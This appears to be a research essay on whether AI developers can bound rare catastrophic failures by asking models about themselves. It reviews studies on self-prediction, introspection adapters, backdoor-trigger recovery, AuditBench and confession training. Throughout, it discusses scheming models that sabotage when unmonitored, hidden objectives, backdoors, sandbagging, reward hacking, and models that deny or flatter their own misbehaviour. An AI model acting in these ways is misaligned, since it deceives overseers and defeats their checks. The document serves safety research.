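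A model's belief about its future behavior can also be false. It may expect to refuse an order and then carry it out, or plan a coup for 2032 and not recognize when that year has come. The evidence on how well models predict their own behavior is mixed. Even when the belief is accurate, the model may not report it, since a model with a plan has an obvious motive to hide it, and training can teach even a model without a plan to give the answer people expect.

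How much a true answer settles depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a model believes that copying itself to an outside server would protect its users. If asked whether it plans to harm anyone, it can truthfully say no, so the developer should ask whether it plans to copy itself, without mentioning motive. Asking "Are you waiting for something?" would miss a schemer that defects at random in one episode in 10 million, because it isn't waiting for anything and would truthfully say no. A better question would ask whether there is any situation, or any fraction of episodes, however small, in which the model would take one of a list of specific actions.

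Finally, the answer can go out of date. The developer asks the model at the start of an episode, but by the time it acts, the model may have a million tokens of context, or notes it saved during earlier tasks. Further training can also change the model. GPT-4o had no particular tendency to give misaligned advice about fishing trips until researchers fine-tuned it on poisonous fish recipes, so an honest denial before the fine-tuning would not have held afterwards. But asking again is much easier than repeating 3 million tests, so a developer could do it after every update, and even in the middle of long episodes.

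### Admitting and denying

An admission depends far less on these conditions, because the developer can often check it. Suppose a model says that it would sabotage its work if it learned that the monitoring was down, and suppose that it really does so half the time. Five tests with the monitoring apparently down would have a 97% chance of producing at least one case of sabotage. If only one ordinary test in a million included that situation, a developer who didn't know about it would need about 6 million tests for a similar chance. Even if the model sabotaged its work only 10% of the time, 29 tests with the monitoring apparently down would give a 95% chance.

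Refuting an admission is harder than confirming it. If the model behaves well in all 29 tests, it may have made the story up, perhaps because its training data contains many novels about treacherous computers, or it may have detected that the monitoring was still running. If the model says it is waiting for the factors of RSA-2048, nobody can stage the test, because nobody knows the factors. The developer could try to find the part of the network that checks them and alter it to accept wrong ones, but this requires a good understanding of the network. Even without confirmation, a developer may sensibly hold back the release, since a false alarm would waste some time and money, while ignoring a true admission could be catastrophic.

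If the model denies that it would ever behave catastrophically, the developer has no specific circumstance to test. One example would confirm an admission, but confirming a denial would require checking every circumstance, which is the search that asking was supposed to avoid. A model with no plan will say no, and so will a schemer that lies well. Clean tests after a denial support the same limit on p as they would without it.

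A developer needs a denial for a safety case, but a denial is not convincing by itself. Its credibility depends chiefly on how often the same way of asking got the truth out of other models, including some that researchers had deliberately given something to admit.

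## Do models know how they tend to behave?

A model can report its own dispositions accurately only if it knows them. To test whether models have this knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) measured how often models did certain things in various situations and asked the models to predict those rates. They then asked the same questions without referring to the model itself.

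The study used nine evaluations. In one, the model answers exam questions and a user insists that a different option is right. The rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. Others measure how often a model lies under pressure, uses forbidden tools, breaks an airline's rules for a pushy customer or resorts to blackmail when its goals are threatened. Each evaluation has multiple conditions, such as exam subjects, and a model's rate usually varies between them. The nine models produced twelve entries because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each tested with reasoning switched on and off. The other six models were small or medium-sized.

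For the basic self-report, Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would take the action. They scored the answers by their correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A score of +1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behavior. A score of 0 means they don't track it at all, and a model that gives the same answer for every condition also gets 0. The table shows averages over models and evaluations.

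| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items and asked about itself | +0.24 |
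| The model, shown the exact test items and asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact test items and asked about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

When models were given only a description, their self-reports were close to useless. Showing them the exact items helped, but the correlation was still only +0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the rates. Asking about AI agents in general, with the same items shown, worked just as well, so there is little sign that the models used knowledge specifically about themselves.

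The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging many answers, which removes noise, so the comparison is a little unfair. A fairer one matches a single model's answers with a single model's behavior. Measured that way, a model's predictions correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with the behavior of other models. A model with much private knowledge of itself should have predicted its own behavior far better.

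A model can have private knowledge of its behavior only where it behaves differently from other models. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to the model, compared with about 97% when the task was to follow an airline's rules. Neither self-reports nor other models' behavior helped much on the airline task. Self-reports scored +0.01, or +0.11 when the model saw how each episode began, and other models' behavior scored −0.09. These figures are rough because there were only seven conditions, but they suggest that a developer who wants to know when a particular agent will break the rules has to run that agent.

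Testing a model on imitations of the real situation may not be enough to predict its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the abstract descriptions, ran each target model on them, and used the results to predict its behavior in the actual evaluations. These predictions scored only +0.14, lower than asking the model about the exact items. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where the invented scenarios scored +0.56 and self-reports scored +0.19.

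### A flattering answer

Models consistently gave more favorable answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower (95% interval: 11 to 19 points). On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher.

Models understated their misbehavior most on PropensityBench, the evaluation with forbidden tools. Every model denied in every condition that it would use the tools, but the models that Blandfort and Pawar could score used them around 42% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 made the same denial and never used the tools in any of the ten test conditions. Models that misbehave often and models that don't are equally likely to make this denial, so it has a Bayes factor of 1, in the terms used for red-teaming, and gives a developer no reason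 to raise or lower their estimate of how often a model misbehaves.

More explicit questions made the denials firmer. In the reward hacking evaluation, the model can earn extra points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. When the question spelled this out, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero. Blandfort and Pawar noticed that models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not"), but estimate a frequency when asked the same question about a typical assistant. A developer therefore has to word its questions so that the model gives a prediction rather than a resolution.

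Reluctance to admit to a behavior may explain some of this. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from opinion surveys in which the model says how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a sensitive behavior should reveal its rate without an open admission. On the four evaluations where they tried this, the estimates did not correlate with the model's behavior, which suggests that reluctance was not the only problem.

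The paper's explanation is that models have learned from text about AI assistants how such assistants generally behave, and apply that picture to themselves. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. That explanation fits the finding that self-reports agreed with one another much better than with the behavior of the model giving them.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

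On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports beat those of the smaller models by only 0.02 (interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries the trend could easily be chance. When the frontier models saw the exact items, their predictions fitted the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. They may understand AI assistants in general better than the smaller models do, but not their own particular tendencies.

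Blandfort and Pawar say their study is limited because they used public evaluations and only low-effort reasoning, and couldn't tell whether models had recognized the evaluations as tests. If a model had, its self-report could match its rate in real use even if it didn't match its measured rate. Three of the 13 predictions they wrote down before scoring the final test data failed. One of these was that frontier models would show no meaningful advantage in self-report, which the data could neither confirm nor refute. The main finding, that asking about AI agents in general works as well as asking about the model, held up.

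### Predicting a single reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a more favorable result by asking an easier question. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict one property of the reply it would give, such as the second character or whether the reply would favor the more wealth-seeking of two options. Then they ran the prompt separately and compared the prediction with the actual reply. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

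Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their behavior about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict its own behavior and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behavior from the same number of examples. Although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, Llama had a 17% advantage in accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behavior with further training that contained no self-predictions, and its self-predictions changed to match. They concluded that models have privileged access to some facts about themselves, meaning information that an outside observer can't get from the training data. The models did not succeed at harder tasks, such as predicting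 properties of a story they would write.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) disputes the inference. Two models differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, so one may predict itself better than it predicts the other without introspecting. For example, a model asked to guess how anyone would finish a sentence will probably give the ending it would write itself. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they showed models exam questions and asked how a different, named model would do on them. The predictions matched the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Working through the questions seems to have given each model some information about itself, which it used whether it was asked about itself or another model.

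Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under this test, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computing or less. Somebody who reads a thermometer and announces that she has a fever has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have read it. They applied the test to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when told to write something crazy and "low" when told to write something factual, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither was better than chance.

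This is a hard test, though, because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores for the next token, so the network has little evidence of the temperature except the text. Song and colleagues also used models without special training, and they accept that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

More recent evidence suggests that models may not always need fine-tuning to predict themselves. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave about ten models four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own reply and recognizing which wording of a question had produced it. Without being fine-tuned for this, the models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), although the objection about differences between models still applies.

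The most relevant task in Naphade and colleagues' study used ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They let each model reason about a dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each action. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning first, which action it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning much more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemma did. So the model had some information about where its reasoning would lead, and asking for a prediction revealed more of it than asking for an immediate answer.

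### From one reply to a rate

Binder and colleagues asked models about their reply to one input at a time. A developer needs more than that to bound p, which is the chance of failure, q(x), averaged over every input x that comes up. Blandfort and Pawar asked for an average of q(x) over a family of inputs, which is much closer in kind to p.

Getting better at predicting its single replies doesn't seem to make a model better at reporting how often it behaves a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models also made large gains on single replies, with little or no change in self-reported rates.

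They offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model reads a prompt, the pass through the network that produces the reply also contains information about that reply, so training only has to connect that information to the model's answer about the reply. A rate over many situations isn't present in any single pass. It follows from the weights as a chess program's win rate follows from its code, and the program doesn't have to store that number anywhere.

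A developer could avoid the problem by asking about one input at a time and adding up the answers. This would take about as many questions as tests, so it would bring back most of the cost of testing. It might still save money on long agent episodes, if the model could read the opening and predict the ending. But the answers would have to be extremely accurate. Over 3 million inputs, a model that is right 99.9% of the time makes about 3,000 mistakes, while a failure rate of one in a million means about three real failures. The developer would also need the inputs, so this method can't cover a trigger that nobody has thought of.

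### The fixed-point problem

If models don't know their own rates, a developer may be able to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar measured how four models answered yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, then fine-tuned each model on its own record. They focused on the "gap", or how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". This gap differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting it. On categories left out of the training, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its own gaps rose from +0.46 to +0.93, and the other three models also improved.

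The trouble is that fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the behavior. Suppose a model gives in to insistent users 40% of the time. The developer trains it to say "40%", and as a side effect it now gives in 25% of the time, so its answer is 15 points too high. The developer can measure again and train it to say "25%", but that may move the behavior again. Write B(M) for the behavior of a model M, and G(M) for the model that results from training the original on B(M). The lesson is correct only if

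B(G(M)) = B(M)

Training the original model on M's record has to produce a model that behaves just as M does. M is then a fixed point, the mathematical term for a point that a procedure leaves unchanged.

Gemma 4 31B nearly reached one in a single round, with its gaps moving by only about 5 percentage points. Llama's gaps moved by about 27 points. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions fitted its old behavior (+0.95) better than its new behavior (+0.85), so they still partly described the model as it was before training. Llama's predictions fitted its new behavior better than its old. A developer can't tell which of these has happened without measuring the behavior again. That is easy for yes-or-no questions, but for a failure rate of one in a million it takes another 3 million tests without a failure after each round of training, which is the testing that asking the model was meant to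 avoid.

Some of the improvement also had little to do with self-knowledge. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22. But the correlation for a prediction based only on other models' behavior rose by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more typical. There were no consistent gains on exam accuracy or on giving in to users. (Fine-tuning a model to disclose a specific behavior that researchers planted in it is a different task.)

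A similar problem arises when researchers train models to report on their internal workings, and there it has a neat solution. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) studied models that contain many small subnetworks called experts, a few of which process each token. He trained the models to answer questions about these experts, such as which one ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess is right one time in 256. Most of the models learned to do far better, although one kind of question, about how much weight the leading expert received, seemed impossible to learn.

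The training also changed which experts the models used, so a fixed list of correct answers would have gone out of date. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same pass through the network that he was using to train the model. When training had changed the choice of expert, the models mostly reported the new one. This method works because looking up the right answer takes almost no computation. A failure rate can't be measured from a single pass, so training a model to report one this way would require a new set of tests at every step.

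### Noticing a thought

A standing plan differs from a rate. When a model is thinking about a plan, the plan must be present in its activations or written reasoning at that moment, and the question is whether the model can notice and report it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tested a related ability, whether a model can notice a thought planted in its activations. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, subtracted the activations for a control text, and treated the difference as the concept of "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported something related to loudness or shouting, before the injection had affected any text from which it could have guessed the answer.

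With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models often add details about their supposed experience that nobody can verify. If each attempt were independent, asking five times would raise the chance of at least one detection to about 67%. But asking again won't help with any thoughts the model never notices.

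In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests the model was checking those earlier activations rather than just judging whether the word fitted.

These results make it more plausible that a model could report a plan it is currently considering, but they don't show that it can report a disposition that isn't active. A model that would sabotage a task if the monitoring went down may have nothing about sabotage in its activations during an ordinary conversation. The planted concepts were also unusually strong and artificial, while a real plan would be part of the model's normal processing. The two Opus models performed best of those Lindsey tested, so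 the ability may improve with general capability. Blandfort and Pawar saw no such trend for descriptions of behavior across situations.

### Do stated preferences predict conduct?

A developer can ask a model what it prefers, rather than what it would do, and infer its behavior from the answers. Researchers call these answers stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which are inferred from the model's actual choices.

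Models' stated preferences can be consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one ranking per model to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in areas such as policy and animals. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking, and the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

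The measured gap between the preferences models state and the choices they make depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. Many studies force a model to choose one of two options even if it has no real preference. Letting models stay neutral or abstain while stating their preferences allowed the researchers to discard weak preferences. The remaining ones matched the models' forced choices in concrete situations substantially better. But when models could also abstain in the concrete situations, they abstained so often that the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below. Reminding models of their stated preferences in the system prompt didn't reliably make their choices match those preferences.

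A developer who sees a reassuring correlation under one format should therefore try another. The choice of format should also depend on the deployment, because some agents can hand a decision to a human while others must act.

However, Blandfort and Pawar cite several papers that found that stated preferences or values predict behavior in particular settings, including *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) by Slama and colleagues at AISI. They object that this research doesn't compare these predictions with ones made without asking the model. If a model says it prefers honesty and then behaves honestly, the match may only show that most AI assistants do both.

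Economic games allow a fairly clean comparison between the preferences models state and how they behave. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used them to predict the outcomes of each game's final round. No moves remain after that round, so planning ahead can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. The effect of the mismatch on partners' payoffs and the environment varied with the game and the model. A developer worried about a model pursuing its own interests would most want to predict the model's own gain.

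### Common behavior and rare behavior

These experiments measure rates of common behaviors. Blandfort and Pawar used 20 questions per exam subject, eight episodes per airline task and 20 samples per blackmail condition. If a model does something once in 1,000 episodes, 20 samples will contain no case of it about 98% of the time. In nine combinations of a model and an evaluation, the behavior never occurred in any test condition, and Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude these because there was no variation to predict. Those models are the most similar to one a developer would want to release.

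Models also had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, so the smallest rate above zero they could report was 1%, which is 10,000 times the limit of one in a million. A model reporting accurately would have had to answer "0" whether its failure rate was one in 5,000 or zero. Naphade and colleagues estimated choices from ten runs per dilemma, which is also too few to reveal a rare choice.

Self-knowledge isn't necessarily worse for rare behavior. A model might be poor at estimating whether it gives in to users 20% or 40% of the time and still know that it has a definite plan to sabotage a task under one condition. But the results for common behavior aren't very encouraging, and models seem to rely on a general picture of AI assistants that would lead almost any of them to deny planning a catastrophe.

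Researchers could test self-prediction at lower rates cheaply. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of about 20% of that rate takes around 25,000 runs. For 23 exam subjects, that is 575,000 short replies per model, or about $575 at a tenth of a cent each. At one in a million, the same experiment would cost about $575,000, although importance sampling might reduce that. The reworded harmful requests from Angell and colleagues would be a good place to start, because Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rates on them differ by several orders of magnitude. A researcher could show Llama pairs of these requests and ask which request in each pair it would be more likely to answer. Its answers would count as self-knowledge only if they were more accurate than those of other models shown the same pairs.

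## Can a model be trained to report behavior it has learned?

Without training for it, models are poor at predicting how often they will do something. They may find it easier to name a particular bad habit, especially one that training has made strong. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it, then asked the models about themselves with no examples in the prompt. Some of the models described the behavior correctly. Li, Phuong and Tan recount in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) that a model that had learned to write code with security flaws could respond, "The code I write is insecure".

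Triggers were much harder for models to report. Betley and colleagues showed backdoored models an example of the bad behavior and asked for a prompt that would lead to it. Without further training, the models' prompts didn't contain the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't produce A when given B. Reversal training is meant to fix this by adding a reversed copy of every training example, so that the model also learns to get from a response to the prompt. After reversal training, larger models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B could produce simple triggers.

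Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite research that may explain the difference. Light fine-tuning often acts like a constant push on the model's activations. Such a push is also present when the model answers questions about itself, and can affect the answers. The effect on self-reports is weaker when the behavior depends on a trigger, presumably because the push is absent until the trigger appears. This is a problem for a developer worried about a standing disposition, which also stays dormant until the right circumstance arises.

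A model can report its behavior accurately without examining itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to choose between options using a random weight for each attribute, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The answers correlated with the actual weights at +0.54 and +0.50. Untrained models' answers correlated at only +0.10 and −0.01, so the weights couldn't be guessed from common sense. But the training may have stored the model's preferences as a fact, which it later recalled like any other.

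A stored fact is just as useful to a developer until further training makes it out of date. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model to explain its behavior on one set of questions while teaching it new behavior on another set, without training it to explain the new behavior. Its explanations were right for 90.5% of the new items and for 79.8% of similar items left out of the training. A model that hadn't learned the new behavior explained it no better than chance. So self-reports can keep up with at least some changes in behavior, which the fixed-point problem had put in doubt.

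### One adapter for many models

If the information is in the model but seldom appears in its answers, a little training might bring it out. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Introspection Adapters* with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad behavior. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's responses while its original weights stay fixed.

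The researchers started from one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, and fine-tuned 682 copies (in eight categories), each with its own behavior. One downplayed fire risks, another got certain questions right only if the prompt contained a password, and another brought up tidal pools in any context. To implant most of these behaviors, the researchers told the original model to act that way, collected its replies and trained a copy on them. They then paired each copy with a first-person description of its behavior, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

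Next, they trained a single adapter across the copies. At each step they attached it to some of the copies, asked general questions such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted the adapter so that each copy gave its own description. Because each copy needs a different answer, the adapter can't just memorize one. In a second round, they sampled reports from copies they had held back, had an AI judge score the reports, and trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over invented ones. A developer can then attach the adapter to any new fine-tuned version of the same original model and ask that version the same questions.

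One of the tests was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as covertly serving one country's interests. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model, used one auditing tool and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The table shows the adapter's results on AuditBench and three other tests.

| Test | With the adapter | For comparison |
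|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models: how often one of the investigator's ten guesses was right | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| A model with 52 habits that exploit flaws in its reward system: habits it admitted over 100 questions | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| Two models that deliberately underperform: share of answers claiming something of the kind | 33.0% | 15.8% for AuditBench models, which don't |
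| Two behaviors that the original model already had: share of answers describing them | 8% and 10% | 22% and 26% when added later; 0% without the adapter |

These are the best results so far on AuditBench, but the lead over the next-best tool is modest. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behavior correctly at least once. But a developer auditing a real model wouldn't know which of its many answers to believe, and Shenoy and colleagues concede that the false-alarm rate is high. A model that has none of the behaviors from the adapter's training still tends to claim one of them.

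The underperforming models came from an exercise at AISI in which ten other detection methods had failed, so any signal is an achievement. But these models claim to underperform only about 2.1 times as often as the others (33.0% compared with 15.8%). A developer can't treat repeated answers from the same model as independent evidence, because a model that wrongly makes the claim once will probably make it again. Shenoy and colleagues also had no harmless Llama models as a control.

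A report that doesn't mention catastrophic behavior is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. On AuditBench, the investigator missed the hidden behavior in 41% of runs. Even with no false positives, a report that doesn't mention the behavior would be at most 2.4 times as likely for a model without it as for a model with it (100% compared with 41%). That is close to the Bayes factor of 2 that Redwood Research expects from red-teaming.

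The model with 52 habits was trained to exploit the reward system and to conceal that aim. With the adapter, it reported many of the habits but never reported that it was trying to get a high score. If a model had a plan to defect, an accurate list of its odd habits might still leave out the plan.

Developers who are worried about a specific behavior, such as sabotage, can get better answers by asking about it directly. When Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about named behaviors, it answered them correctly more than 90% of the time. The adapters also worked better on larger models. On new behaviors from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, while models without an adapter stayed below 10% at every size.

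Training on seven categories of behavior instead of one raised the share of correct reports on familiar kinds of behavior from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the same 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, and adding more brought no further improvement. The choice of categories also mattered. Adding 100 harmless characters to the training of a Llama adapter reduced correct reports on some of the misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many benign examples biased the adapter toward reporting harmless behavior. If so, the reports depend partly on what behavior the adapter's developers expected to find when they chose its training examples.

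### An adapter made for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested how far developers could rely on the earlier adapter, using eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behavior, and the eighth was a control that had only learned to give thorough answers. They asked each one 100 general questions, sampled five answers per question, and counted a hit when at least one of the five described the target behavior.

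The hit rate ranged from 1.00 to 0.00, and it was hard to see why. The adapter scored 1.00 on a model that slipped French phrases into its English replies and 0.00 on a model that switched to French altogether. When Kutsyk and Zieliński implanted the French-phrase behavior again with different technical settings, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.10. In the two worst cases, at least 99% of the answers confidently described a wrong behavior. An adapter that passes every test on one set of model organisms may therefore fail completely on another model.

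Their remedy is to train a new adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. The developer runs the model on up to 500 of its training prompts and the same number of ordinary prompts, and records the activations just before each reply. The difference between the average activations on the two sets gives a direction that roughly represents what the model learned to do. The developer then trains the adapter to complete answers such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that..." while keeping that direction active. A penalty during training stops the model from acting out the behavior, for example by replying in French when it should say that it replies in French.

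The average hit rate over the eight models rose from 0.39 to 0.66, and no model scored below 0.10. Wrong claims fell from 59% of all answers to 29%, which is still high. When independent raters checked the AI judge's labels, the reduction shrank from a factor of about 2 to between 1.3 and 1.7.

Some reports described behavior that wasn't in the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the experiment with poisoned fish recipes, and their model reported "adding a dash of danger" to its replies. The data contained only recipes, but the model also gave dangerous advice on other subjects when the sea came up. A developer would want to know about that kind of side effect. However, raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the AI judge had classed as describing a general tendency.

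The self-reports also emerged later than the behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at several points in its training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 when the model had learned about a quarter of the difference between triggered and normal replies, and it rose above 0.50 only once the model had learned about 70%. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that accurate self-reports lagged far behind the behavior and then appeared suddenly. A model that sabotages a quarter of its tasks when nobody is watching would be extremely dangerous, but it might not yet be able to report the sabotage.

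Two features of the method limit its use in bounding rare failures. The practice answers encourage the model to admit to something unusual, so they don't teach it to say that there is nothing to report. The method also needs data in which the behavior is concentrated, and in these experiments at least 30% of the examples for each hidden behavior showed it. A frontier developer has its training data, but it can't pick out a few hundred examples that taught the model to defect, and there may not be any.

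Like the earlier adapter, the new one gets the model to identify its behavior but not what triggers it. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored the reports only on the behavior, and found that reports that got it right often included an invented trigger, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. A developer with the wrong trigger can't look up how often the real one occurs or reproduce it in tests.

### Getting a model to name its trigger

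Shen and colleagues tackled the trigger directly. They assumed that the developer knows what a backdoor does, for example that it makes the model answer harmful requests, but not what sets it off. They tested five backdoors on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To score a guess, they compared it with the true trigger:

awareness = (tokens in both the guess and the trigger) / (tokens in either)

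An exact match scores 1 and a guess with nothing in common scores 0. The model gets several guesses per prompt, and only the best one counts.

Reversal training, which had helped the larger models, did almost nothing here. In a trial with two of the backdoors, scores stayed at 0.02 and 0.042 even when the models had 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning:

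1. The model sees a request that it ought to refuse, without the trigger, together with an explanation of what a backdoor is.
2. It reasons about itself and proposes a trigger.
3. Software attaches the proposed trigger to ten such requests and runs the model as it was before this stage.
4. A judge counts how often the bad behavior appears. The model's reward depends on that success rate, with a bonus for short triggers.
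5. Training makes successful guesses more likely, and the software keeps the best ones and feeds them back in later.

At first, nearly every guess fails. One model whose trigger was the word "SUDO" began by proposing "fake weight loss drug", which did nothing. Later it proposed a phrase that happened to contain "SUDO", earned a high reward, and soon dropped the rest of the phrase. The reward jumped suddenly in four of the five cases. With five guesses per prompt, awareness rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The model that scored 0.54 proposed five repetitions of a symbol when its full trigger had ten, but five were enough to trigger the behavior.

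A developer that knows the trigger can train the backdoor away. Shen and colleagues did this for the "SUDO" model, cutting the success rate of triggered requests from 79% to 5%. When they used triggers guessed after reversal training alone, the rate fell only to 71%.

The method is also a search, so it isn't obvious that it improved the model's self-knowledge. The model proposes triggers, and the software tests them on the actual model and keeps the successful ones. Something in the model does seem to guide the search, since reinforcement learning failed without the reversal training beforehand. But that training used the poisoned data, in which the trigger appeared about a thousand times or more. A developer whose model acquired its disposition in some other way has no such examples to reverse.

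Testing the guesses takes far fewer runs than counting failures. With 100 prompts, eight guesses per prompt, ten tests per guess and ten rounds of training, it takes about 80,000 replies, compared with 3 million tests without a failure for a bound of one in a million. But the software must be able to set up each guessed trigger in a test, which rules out the factors of RSA-2048 and the news of 2032. The method works best on triggers short enough to guess by luck, because a half-correct guess at something like a 64-bit password earns no reward.

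Combining the methods looks promising. An introspection adapter can suggest what a model does wrong without identifying what triggers it, and Shen and colleagues' method starts from the bad behavior and searches for its trigger. The adapter's false alarms would then matter less, since the search would usually find no working trigger for an invented behavior. False leads remain a danger, as in red-teaming. Shen and colleagues' coding model produced many phrases that nobody had implanted but that still led to insecure code.

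### Admitting an act and forecasting one

A model can have accurate information about its own behavior and still deny that behavior. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes, using only trivial ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model learns to reply honestly. They trained the model on the false answers as well as the admissions.

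They then tested the trained model on four long tasks in which the system prompt gave it a secret objective and told it not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to arrange a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Ordinary GPT-4.1 denied having a secret objective every time. After the training, the model admitted having one almost every time, with false alarms in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives caught with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. With so few false alarms, that means the model missed about 4% of secret objectives. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

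After the training, the model was more likely to confess its secret objectives, but it still completed them about as often as before. The effect on confession depended on what the model believed. In one variation, Li and colleagues used very hard questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly. Training it to admit errors it didn't believe it had made removed most of the effect. Training it to stand by its beliefs, even false ones, restored much of the effect. This suggests that the model learned to report its beliefs, which is what a developer wants.

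Part of the effect may have come from the model getting worse at following system prompts in general. It obeyed them over a conflicting user 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since a system prompt had told it to keep the secret, a less obedient model would confess more. The secret was also written plainly in the model's context. Li and colleagues warn that the results may differ for objectives acquired through training, because a model might pursue one without being able to describe it.

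OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using a similar idea in reinforcement learning. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task isn't penalized for admitting it.

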